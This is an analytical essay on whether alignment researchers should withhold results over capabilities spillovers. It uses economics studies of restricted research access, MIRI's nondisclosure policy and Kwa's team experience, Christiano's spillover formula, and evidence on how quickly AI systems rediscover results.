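The new research was also more varied. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues* (2016), a summary of the published study, papers that cite a given mouse usually introduce fewer new keywords over time because they cover familiar ground. After the agreements, papers citing the Cre-lox and Onco mice began introducing more new keywords. The final version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found no reduction in the number of new mice scientists created, even though the owner of a method could charge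 less for its use.

The 30% may overstate the gain to science as a whole. A laboratory that started using Onco mice in 2001 may have switched from knock-out mice. That would raise citations in one group and lower them in the other without adding any research.

### Celera's genes

A much shorter restriction also had lasting effects. In 2001 the company Celera held data on 1,682 human genes that the publicly funded Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could view the data, and academics could use it for noncommercial research, but companies needed a license to develop products from it. Celera's control of each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

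Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, counted the later publications that linked each gene to a trait or disease. By 2009 Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. But the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera may have ended up with less promising ones.

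Williams dealt with this in two ways. She followed the same genes over time and found that publications on a gene increased once Celera lost control of it. She also compared the Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not reliably predict in which of those years the project would reach it, so the extra year of restriction was close to accidental.

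The genes released in 2002 and 2003 were soon attracting similar numbers of new papers each year. But scientists still knew less in total about the 2003 group, and its progress in any given year was statistically indistinguishable from that of the 2002 group one year earlier. The extra year of restriction may therefore have set research back by a full year that scientists never made up. Across all her comparisons, Williams estimated that restriction reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30%.

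She did not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 and moved its target to 2003 after Celera began competing with it. If the competition caused that change, research on many genes started earlier than it otherwise would have.

Other restrictions on genes seem to have done little harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research and investment. Patents require disclosure, but Celera's data could also be viewed, so disclosure alone does not explain the different results. The effect probably depends on the exact terms of access, so it is risky to treat 20 to 30% as the usual loss from a restriction.

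### Secret patents

DuPont and Celera restricted access to things that other scientists knew existed. The US Patent Office went further during the Second World War, when it ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The applications covered subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and an inventor who disclosed one could go to prison for up to two years. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

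Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this common end date to measure the effect of secrecy. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each year's secret patents with other patents from the same year and technical class, then checked whether the early secret patents had done worse by this measure than the late ones. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions, and the secret patents went on to receive more citations.

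Gross found no difference across all patents, but among those belonging to firms and inventors without government contracts for war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Contractors' patents showed no such difference. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to others who needed it, especially military suppliers, and this limited sharing may have preserved much of its usefulness. If so, sharing alignment results within a trusted group could avoid much of the loss. But contractors also had the government as a customer, and Gross could not separate the two explanations.

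Patents filed three or four years after a secret invention were less likely to cite it if it had been secret for longer, but this difference faded among patents filed later. Secrecy seems to have delayed inventors from building on the work by a few years, not stopped them permanently.

Secrecy also affected what firms did next. Among firms without war contracts, a ten-percentage-point increase in the secret share of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field went with a four-point drop in its chance of patenting in that field between 1946 and 1950. Small firms reacted most strongly. Firms may have kept inventing and stopped applying for patents, but Gross considers this less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones. Secrecy can therefore lead people to avoid research on a subject. An alignment researcher who expects to be unable to publish on one subject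 has a reason to choose another, especially early in a career.

Secrecy also reduced commercial use, at least for a while. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in the product catalogs of DuPont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly. Customers may not have lost much, since other products could have done the same jobs.

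The secrecy orders achieved their purpose. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended in 1945. Gross could not determine how much the program reduced American invention overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests the total effect may have been limited.

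### Scientists cut off by war

Much alignment research consists of concepts and arguments rather than physical products like mice and chemicals, so a closer parallel is the collapse of scientific exchange during the First World War. Starting in 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived very late, and organizers canceled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies.

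In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other side in the First World War with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied on foreign work much more than American biologists had, and after 1914 their output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other side's research also produced less Nobel-nominated work.

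War disrupts science in many ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested several other explanations. The result held when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons research. Scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at a higher rate. Scientists apparently stopped citing the enemy's recent papers because they had not seen them, rather than out of hostility, since they did not turn away from the enemy's prewar papers in the same way.

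Losing the very best work did the most damage. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers suffered at least twice the loss of those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. If alignment research is similar, withholding a few exceptional results could cause much of the possible loss, even if researchers published nearly everything else. Those results may also be the most useful to people building stronger systems, so their importance is not in itself a reason to release them.

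The 30% figure is for scientists who lost access to much of the world's leading research for years. A single unpublished alignment paper would have a far smaller effect.

### How far the findings apply to alignment

All of these studies begin with existing research, so none of them directly measures the loss from researchers choosing not to do a project. Murray and colleagues did note that scientists deterred by DuPont's terms took up other projects. Science lost the difference in value between the projects they wanted to do and the ones they chose instead. The same applies when alignment researchers drop a risky topic.

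The small size of the alignment field reduces some harms of withholding research and increases others. When only a few groups work on a problem, a team can tell all of them privately, so existing researchers lose little. But a small field also depends more on newcomers, whom private sharing tends to miss. And with fewer groups working on each problem, it may take longer for somebody else to discover and publish the withheld result. Celera's customers knew that the public project would release the same data within about two years, but nobody can promise a similar date for an alignment idea.

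A withheld conceptual result is easier to replace than a withheld mouse or gene sequence, because another researcher can come up with the same idea independently or hear it in conversation, with no need for a license or a breeding colony. But researchers cannot ask for an idea they have never heard of, whereas scientists who could not get a Cre-lox mouse knew what they were missing, and many complained until the NIH intervened.

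How much a delay matters also depends on when it happens. Inventors who got access to a wartime patent three years late could still use it in the 1950s. But if a safety method is needed before a particular generation of AI systems arrives, one that comes a year after those systems may be too late to prevent the harm. The same delay would matter much less for a method that nobody will need for another decade.

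Murray and colleagues and Williams treat later research as a benefit, so they count any reduction in it as a cost. The largest difference in the alignment case is that people who withhold research often want to slow some of the work that would follow. Suppose a result would lead to 100 further papers, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities, and secrecy prevents 30% of each. The loss would be 30 papers by Williams's method. Someone worried about how soon advanced AI will arrive would count the six missing safety papers as a loss and the 24 missing capabilities papers as a gain.

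Secrecy may also reduce safety and capabilities work by different amounts. If the team shares the result with most safety researchers, keeping it from everyone else may prevent only one or two of the safety papers and still prevent the 24 capabilities papers. If large AI companies discover the result independently but small academic safety groups don't, secrecy could prevent most of the safety papers and hardly any of the capabilities work.

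## MIRI's policy of not disclosing research by default

MIRI chose to restrict its own research, unlike DuPont and the wartime Patent Office, which restricted other people's. Under MIRI's November 2018 policy, most new results stayed internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the normal academic practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to.

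Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI at the time, explained the decision in *2018 Update*, a long post he wrote with other staff. He wrote that he was describing his reasoning and did not expect the post to convince every reasonable person to make the same choice.

### What MIRI was working on

MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which Soares defined roughly as becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which the best mathematicians of 1700 could not reason about coherently. A student today can, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought people in 2018 were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

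In 2017 MIRI started writing software to test ideas of this kind. One hope was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. The new method would apply just as broadly but produce systems that people could understand and direct. MIRI was not trying to make it faster or cheaper than existing methods. Still, success would have meant a new general way to build AI, so the staff understandably worried about who else might use it.

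### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why he could not tell whether the results would be safe to share.

Soares wrote that if MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, because they would make AI safer without making it more powerful. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the rounding errors that can build up over a long computer calculation by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. Tracking the errors this way makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster.

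Probability theory is different. The people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily, even though it can't itself sort pictures of cats from other pictures, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's discoveries were like probability theory, they might lead to more powerful AI in a way nobody had foreseen, and Soares was much less sure that sharing them would do good.

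He expected that MIRI would find it very hard to know in advance which kind of discovery it had made, since the important consequences might appear five or ten years later. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative and might need to delay publication for a very long time.

Soares noted that this danger matters less if powerful AI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how companies build it. He did not want to rely on short timelines, since MIRI's staff disagreed about them. But by his reasoning, the argument for keeping basic theory secret weakens as powerful AI approaches, even though people often cite short timelines as a reason for more caution.

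Some of MIRI's reasons for not publishing had nothing to do with danger. Soares compared MIRI's research at the time to the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He thought most scientists could reasonably wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time from the research, and he had often found that people who read MIRI's papers misunderstood their purpose. MIRI would probably have left some of this work unpublished even if it had posed no risk, so it would be wrong to count all its unpublished work as a cost of worrying about spillovers.

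### Closed rooms

One reason for the policy was that secrecy seemed to help MIRI's researchers have ideas. Many of them, including Soares, knew that an insight about alignment could also advance capabilities, and they tended to avoid new ideas until they had considered the consequences. At retreats and in designated rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a lengthy process, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely.

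If worrying about publication keeps researchers from having some ideas, comparing a secret result with the same result in public misses part of the effect of secrecy, because the result might not exist if researchers expected to publish everything. Secrecy would then allow more research to be done, but more of it would be unavailable to others. Soares thought the ideas people were avoiding might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

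The evidence consists of researchers' own reports that they felt freer, which doesn't show that they produced better work. A retreat also differs from an ordinary week in other ways. In its update for the year, MIRI (2020) observed that small research retreats often led to unusually productive conversations. It presumed that much of the retreats' energy came from being new and short, though it suspected other causes too.

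Privacy may help researchers, but they mainly need it while they are working out an idea. Soares described the policy as letting colleagues share insights with one another before reviewing whether they are safe to share with the world. A group could get that benefit and still publish most of its results after the review. MIRI's default went further by requiring a reason to release each result.

### The costs MIRI expected

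Soares expected the policy to have several substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers would be harder, visitors and outside scientists could give less feedback, and donors would have less work to evaluate. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. He planned to offset some of the recruiting problem but expected most of the other drawbacks to remain in full. He was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere, because few of them seemed to benefit from MIRI's unfinished ideas. Overall, he predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research.

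Donors kept supporting MIRI, at least at first. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it raised enough in 2020 and 2021 that it did not need to run another fundraiser for six years. But an organization with a few large donors can explain its work to them privately. When MIRI asked the public for money again in 2025, a potential donor immediately asked what its earlier funding had produced.

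The prediction about speed is harder to check. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it dropped the research as its main focus, partly because the work was moving too slowly. The work could have been even slower in public, and there is no comparison case to test this.

### A research program that "largely failed"

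In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new projects.

Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Secrecy might have contributed to poor execution by keeping out people who could have caught mistakes, but Soares did not name it as a cause.

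The program might well have failed even if MIRI had published its research, because finding a replacement for the method behind nearly all modern AI was always unlikely. Soares had guessed in 2018 that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work, so publishing it might have brought little useful criticism. But a single good objection might have been enough to expose a fatal flaw. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and this research had been its largest focus for several years, so finding such a flaw even six months earlier would have saved a good deal of money and researchers' time.

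It is just as uncertain what the secrecy protected. MIRI announced the failure but kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not check whether the work contained anything useful for capabilities or for other alignment groups. An approach that failed at alignment was probably less useful for either purpose than a successful one. But a company might still have found a use for part of it, and another group might have avoided trying the same approach.

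MIRI still published some research under the policy. In 2020 its researchers released work on Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents and their surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. But MIRI kept most of its other research private and warned that the public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

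MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now the organization's top priority, because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. MIRI continued to support some technical research.

The main text of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser post did not discuss the nondisclosure policy, but a MIRI employee answered questions about it in the comments. A potential donor had assumed that MIRI could not list its past output because the work was too dangerous to describe. The employee replied that people slightly overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. MIRI had adopted its closed-by-default rule because of that fear, but it had other reasons for not publishing a full list of outputs and budgets, including wanting the freedom to try many unlikely ideas without justifying each one.

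When asked about past successes and failures, the employee called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. This was a personal opinion, not MIRI's official position. The dates don't fit well with the program that began in 2017, because its leaders had lost confidence in it by the end of 2020, so the employee may have meant a later stage of that program or a different project.

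The same employee considered MIRI's earlier work on the theory of agents a clear success, since many of its ideas had become basic to how other people discuss the subject. MIRI had published much of that work, and ideas can only spread this way if other people have read them. A secret program would look like a failure by this measure even if it had made excellent progress, so the success of the earlier work does not show that openness improved the research.

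### Soares's project with Kwa and others

A smaller project shows in more detail how confidentiality worked day to day. From September 2022 to September 2023, Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI on a team with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and, later, three others. Soares mentored them loosely. They began with his idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not, and then studied idealized forms of goal-directed thinking.

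In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue, Kwa answered questions from the users Bird Concept and Raemon, and three of his teammates added their own accounts. Kwa was disappointed with the team's results. The team would take up a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days to a few months.

The team could share its own ideas as it saw fit, but Kwa understood that sharing Soares's ideas required Soares's approval. The two were hard to tell apart, because the purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thought. Before sharing anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about which insights had come from which earlier ones. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

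Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team because he considered them close to capabilities insights. As Kwa understood it, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that good researchers could manage without them and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa thought that full access would probably have made the project more successful. In 2018 Soares had defended secrecy partly because it let colleagues talk freely among themselves. On this project, concern about leaks limited what he told the team he was mentoring, so the project had some of the drawbacks of secrecy without that benefit.

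### Kwa's estimate of the risk

The team feared that Soares's way of thinking was useful for both alignment and capabilities. If they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, it might spread through the field and reach OpenAI, where it would speed up progress. A commenter called this an extraordinary thing to believe, and Kwa replied in the dialogue's comments with some numbers he described as very rough.

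Kwa gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, he put the chance that it would spread at 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if the team talked to many people without publishing. The total risk is the product of the two probabilities. Kwa recalled that he had earlier had more confidence in some of the methods and would have put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 45%.

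| Chance that the ideas help capabilities | Risk if careful | Risk if widely discussed | Risk added by discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (at the time of the comments) | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 percentage points |
| 45% (earlier) | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 percentage points |

Secrecy burdens the team every time, but on the lower estimate it makes no difference to capabilities about 19 times out of 20, either because the ideas are useless for advancing capabilities or because secrecy doesn't change whether they spread.

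That does not settle whether secrecy was a mistake. If a leak would do as much harm as the project's success would do good, wide discussion would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 5.25 percentage points. If the project started with a 5% chance, discussion would have to more than double it, and on Kwa's earlier estimate it would have to more than quadruple it. Explaining the original worry, Kwa similarly said that an inexperienced team has little chance of a big success, but its ideas might leak whether it succeeds or not, so the project could easily do more harm than good.

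The result depends heavily on the size of the harm, which Kwa did not estimate. If a leak would bring powerful AI only a few days closer, as Christiano guessed about his own early work, a 5% chance of one may be worth accepting for better research. The probabilities are also uncertain. If the chance that the ideas help capabilities is really 1%, wide discussion adds only about a third of a percentage point to the risk.

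### Whether the team was too cautious

Kwa concluded that the team had been "overly cautious" and should have shared more, because it never had enough evidence that Soares's way of thinking was dangerous. The drop from 45% to 15% also suggests that the right amount of caution changed during the project. Kwa argued that once the team was stuck, its secrets were probably less dangerous and outside help was worth more.

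Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had once worked at MIRI. He pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely. Kwa had also joined partly because he hoped Soares understood dangers that the rest of the field was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center was already thinking about them.

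Talking to one trusted critic is also much less risky than talking to everyone. If talking to the critic had raised the chance of spread from 15% to 17%, for example, the added risk would have been 0.3 percentage points on Kwa's lower estimate. The delay in consulting Shlegeris therefore looks like a clearer mistake than the decision not to discuss the work widely.

Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, disagreed with Kwa and found the confidentiality rules basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He thought poor communication between Soares and the team had roughly halved its speed. Barnett's view was somewhere between theirs. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction that he said he would not have found without Soares.

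The team's members also had little research experience, and they met Soares for about four hours a day during one week in every six, which Kwa thought was far too infrequent. Soares replied that he had been reluctant from the start to give the project much time, and that he and Hebbar had compromised on occasional mentoring. With several possible causes, nobody can say how much of the failure was due to secrecy.

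Soares also replied in the comments to the charge that he held an extraordinary belief. He wrote that he gave some probability to having ideas that could speed up capabilities, which is very different from being confident that any particular idea would work. Kwa's 15% is compatible with that, so the two may have disagreed less about the danger than about how much secrecy it justified.

They also remembered the rules differently. According to Soares, the team owed its confidentiality to Hebbar and to Hebbar's judgment, and Soares had tried to tell everyone so. Kwa first wrote that not sharing Soares's ideas was a condition of working with him. He later corrected this to say that Soares had demanded it only in a couple of cases and that the team had generally preferred to ask him. Some of the caution therefore seems to have come from the team itself.

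Another commenter had heard that MIRI's confidentiality rules were close to paralyzing for some people, but pointed out that anyone who found them too burdensome could decline to work under them. That is a fair answer to a participant's complaint, but it does not help outside researchers who might have used the work and had no say in the rules.

Kwa proposed that a team like his should work in public until it starts producing impressive results, then go private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so the team would have time to switch. This would work well if the danger lay in particular results, but the team had been worried about a way of thinking, which could have spread to other researchers long before anyone produced a result impressive enough to prompt the switch.

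## Weighing spillovers against safety progress

Thomas Kwa estimated the chance that his team's ideas would leak, but not how much harm a leak would do. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, thought arguments about spillovers often lacked such numbers. In a forum comment, he proposed a short formula for comparing the harm from spillovers with the benefits of safety research.

### Christiano's formula

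Spillover cost as a share of the value of safety work = *A* × *B* × *C*

*A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they choose safety projects without worrying about spillovers, divided by how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. (This is Christiano's *B*, not the benefit of releasing a result.) *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the good of speeding up safety research by a month.

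Suppose safety researchers are 1% of the field. If they all spent a month on capabilities, they would add roughly 1% of a month's progress. If *B* is 10%, a month of safety work adds a tenth of that as a by-product, or 0.1% of a month. If a month of capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the spillovers cancel 1% of the safety work's value. Christiano thought *A* was between 1% and 10%, so the spillovers would cancel between 1% and 10% of that value.

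He set *C* at 10 because the world loses a month of every kind of preparation when powerful AI arrives a month sooner, and safety research is only one of them. If there were ten equally important kinds, *C* would be about 10. He thought *C* used to be much lower, when little useful preparation was going on, and expected it to rise as the rest of the world responded to AI.

Christiano also noted that more computing power, experience with products and a growing workforce bring powerful AI closer too, and he credited capabilities research with less than 30% of the total. Multiplying the range by 0.3 gives 0.3% to 3%, which fits his personal estimate of about 1%.

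The answer changes completely with other values of *B*. In this table *C* is always 10.

| *B* | Spillover cost if *A* = 1% | Spillover cost if *A* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano) | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100%, spillovers cancel all the benefit of safety research. Christiano's impression was that many people in the safety community put *B* near 1, and near 10 for "good alignment work". He agreed that spillovers would be a major consideration in choosing projects if *B* were 10. People's estimates of *B* differ by a factor of 100, so whether they think spillovers matter depends largely on which estimate they hold.

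A value of 10 would mean that researchers advance capabilities ten times more by working on safety than by working on capabilities directly. That could happen if safety researchers pursue a deep understanding of AI that companies neglect, but companies that noticed would have a strong reason to pursue it too.

But Christiano's guess that his own early work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent is hard to reconcile with his low estimate, because the average person in a field of many thousands of researchers contributes far less than that. *B* could still be low, since he might have sped AI up even more by working on capabilities directly. In that case, though, *A* understates how much safety researchers could contribute to capabilities, because it is only a head count.

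### The cost of avoiding risky topics

Christiano also thought that avoiding spillovers would hinder safety research considerably. He guessed that if safety researchers completely avoided 30% of possible topics, the loss would be at least two to four times worse than if they scaled everything down, citing diminishing returns and researchers getting in one another's way.

Twice 30% is 60%, which is possible. Four times 30% is 120%, more than the field's whole output, so the upper figure can't be a literal loss of output. It makes more sense if "scaling down" means cutting staff. If the remaining researchers can cover some of the work, losing 30% of researchers might reduce output by only 15% to 20%, and four times that is 60% to 80%.

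Diminishing returns alone do not produce a loss as large as 60%. If 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten equally valuable topics, and each topic's output grows with the square root of the number of people on it, then abandoning three topics and moving those researchers evenly to the other seven reduces total output by about 16%. For a 60% loss, the abandoned topics have to be much more valuable than the others, or the others have to depend on them. Both are plausible. If 307th is right that promising alignment work tends to have implications for capabilities, the topics abandoned as risky would be the valuable ones.

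On Christiano's figures, avoiding whole topics would be a mistake, because even a 16% loss is larger than the 1% to 10% total loss from spillovers. But with *B* at 1 and *A* at 10%, avoiding whole topics would be well worth it if those topics caused most of the spillovers.

### From the whole field to one paper

*B* is an average over many projects, and few of them may be close to it. Suppose 99 projects have a *B* of 0.01 and one has a *B* of 10. The average is about 0.11, close to Christiano's figure, but the one project causes about 90% of the spillovers. Stopping it would remove most of the harm, while a general policy of caution would mostly burden the other 99.

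The most dangerous of the 100 projects is difficult to recognize. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who examined whether researchers should publish interpretability work, warned that somebody who has safely published five minor results should not conclude that a major one will be safe. They also thought that interpretability research was likely to help capabilities roughly in proportion to its usefulness for alignment, in which case the most dangerous project may also be the most useful for alignment.

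*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a LessWrong post, adapts Christiano's formula to individual publications. It compares how many people would use a result for alignment and for capabilities, how much progress they would make with it, and how good or bad that progress would be.

Counting users would be misleading because the alignment field is much smaller than the capabilities field. Suppose a result saves a month of work for each of 10 safety researchers in a field of 500, and for each of 100 capabilities researchers in a field of 50,000. The result speeds up safety by 2% of a month and capabilities by 0.2% of a month. If *C* is 10, the harm and the good are equal, even though ten times as many people used the result for capabilities.

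The post's author thought a simple assessment like this should take only a few minutes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that it involved "ridiculously hard questions" that he struggled to answer about his own work. He wrote that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm their papers could do, and that the resulting anxiety makes them more likely to leave the field. The author later added a note agreeing with Nanda, explaining that as a newcomer they had been unable to judge how dangerous a result was, and that extreme caution had held back their progress.

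### Serial and parallel research

Christiano's formula treats every month of safety progress as equally valuable. Soares rejects this in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which extra people can't speed up. If general AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that research also completes all 900 of the parallel years.

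This result depends heavily on the assumption that general AI is 26 years away. If it were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm in this model. Since nobody knows the date, suppose general AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now. The chance of finishing the 25-year pieces in time is then 50%, and bringing the date forward by two years lowers it to about 43%. Bringing the date forward by a week, which is nearer to the lower estimates for RLHF, lowers the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

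Soares considers theoretical work mostly serial, because a field may need several generations of researchers to find the right concepts. Studying how existing models behave is more parallel. He is therefore more willing to accept spillovers from theory than from experiments, as long as theorists do not publish large advances.

Christiano replied that Soares had given no real evidence or argument that alignment is serial while capabilities research is parallel. A commenter on Soares's post asked whether building general AI might also require long sequences of steps. If it does, a spillover brings general AI closer only when it shortens one of those sequences. Another commenter thought that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that wars have shown how much more people can speed up engineering. A defender of Soares answered that alignment is not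 yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what the engineers should build.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* supports the view that technological progress in general has serial limits. It argues that progress depends on the amount of research effort and on people's ability to divide the work and combine the results, and that the scarcer of the two sets the pace. Teams of AI agents can improve the ability to divide and combine work. This might shorten Soares's 25-year pieces of alignment work, but it might also remove whatever serial limits now slow capabilities.

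### The value of waiting

A team that waits before publishing can still change its mind, and the formula leaves this out. Suppose a result has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Publishing it now is worth 2 units on average. Suppose also that waiting a year reduces the benefit by a fifth, but the team learns during that year whether the result is harmful. If it then publishes only when the result is beneficial, waiting is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 units on average. Waiting is better, even though publishing immediately would also do more good than harm on average.

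Waiting to publish helps only if the team learns something in the meantime. Otherwise it faces the same gamble a year later with less to gain. The consequences that worried Soares at MIRI might have taken five or ten years to appear, and few teams can wait that long. But a team might learn a good deal in a week by asking a trusted engineer how a company would use the result.

The size of the harm matters too. A commenter on *The Security Mindset* pointed out that almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences, so anyone who appeals to irreversibility must also argue that the expected harm is large. If every number in the example were a thousand times smaller, waiting would still be the better choice, but the gain would hardly justify the time spent discussing it.

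### Byrnes's rule

Waiting is also less useful when someone else is about to publish the same idea. This affects the rule Byrnes gives in his reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, which is to keep an idea private if others are bound to discover it.

Suppose the public use of an idea would do 2 units of good and 3 units of harm each month. Withholding it prevents 12 units of net harm if somebody else publishes it after a year, but only 1 unit if somebody does so after a month. Wrongly withholding a helpful idea also does much less harm when others will soon rediscover it. But some drawbacks of secrecy, such as having to review what to share and losing credit for the discovery, do not shrink in proportion to the delay, so the sooner others will find an idea, the less reason there is to withhold it.

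The rule helps less with unusual ideas, which others might not find for decades. Soares thought that unconventional research was less likely than mainstream research to shorten timelines, but might shorten them by more if it did. Keeping such an idea secret could prevent a lot of harm, but it could also permanently deprive alignment researchers of it.

Byrnes has described refusing to tell other alignment researchers how he thinks general AI will work. He suggests they do something else until someone publishes the answer, or make plans for several possible answers. But he expects researchers in the last stage before general AI to be desperately short of time, and says conceptual work probably takes years. If an idea becomes public only at that stage, most researchers will have to do all the safety work that depends on it in those last months. Byrnes can do some of that work privately in the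 meantime, but only as much as one person can.

A researcher who withholds an idea does not fully control when it is released. If ten groups have the same idea, the least cautious one decides when it comes out, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### How quickly AI systems rediscover results

AI systems can now rederive some unpublished results within a day. The First Proof project collects problems that mathematicians have solved without making their solutions public. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten such problems and up to 24 hours. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof. The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. For instance, three solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor.

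The project repeated the test four months later on new problems with slightly longer solutions. First Proof (2026) reported that the best of five systems solved nine of the ten problems, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. A single OpenAI model solved seven for a total of $36. At that price, a small academic group can rederive a result almost as easily as a large company can.

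But First Proof gave the systems the exact statements to prove, whereas a team that withholds a paper usually withholds the question too. Abouzaid and colleagues also noted that they had no way to test whether AI can devise useful definitions and frameworks, the kind of work Soares considers most serial.

Making a question public can be enough for separate teams to answer it at almost the same time. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two teams that submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography about three hours apart in July 2026. Both had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and a researcher on each team had heard the question in a talk roughly two weeks earlier. Prabhanjan Ananth, one of the researchers, said that when somebody mentions an open problem, people now start by checking whether GPT can solve it. An alignment team that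 publishes a question but withholds the answer may therefore keep it secret for only a few weeks.

Software security has dealt with rediscovery for longer, because people who find a flaw must decide whether to keep it secret. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) estimated a 5.7% chance per year that somebody else would find a given secret flaw. A separate dataset of more than 4,300 flaws gave 15% to 20%.

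Recent reports suggest much faster rediscovery. Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. In the same email discussion, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within a few days of each other. Another participant argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as public knowledge. These are developers' impressions, and the older figures cover different kinds of flaws, so the comparison is rough.

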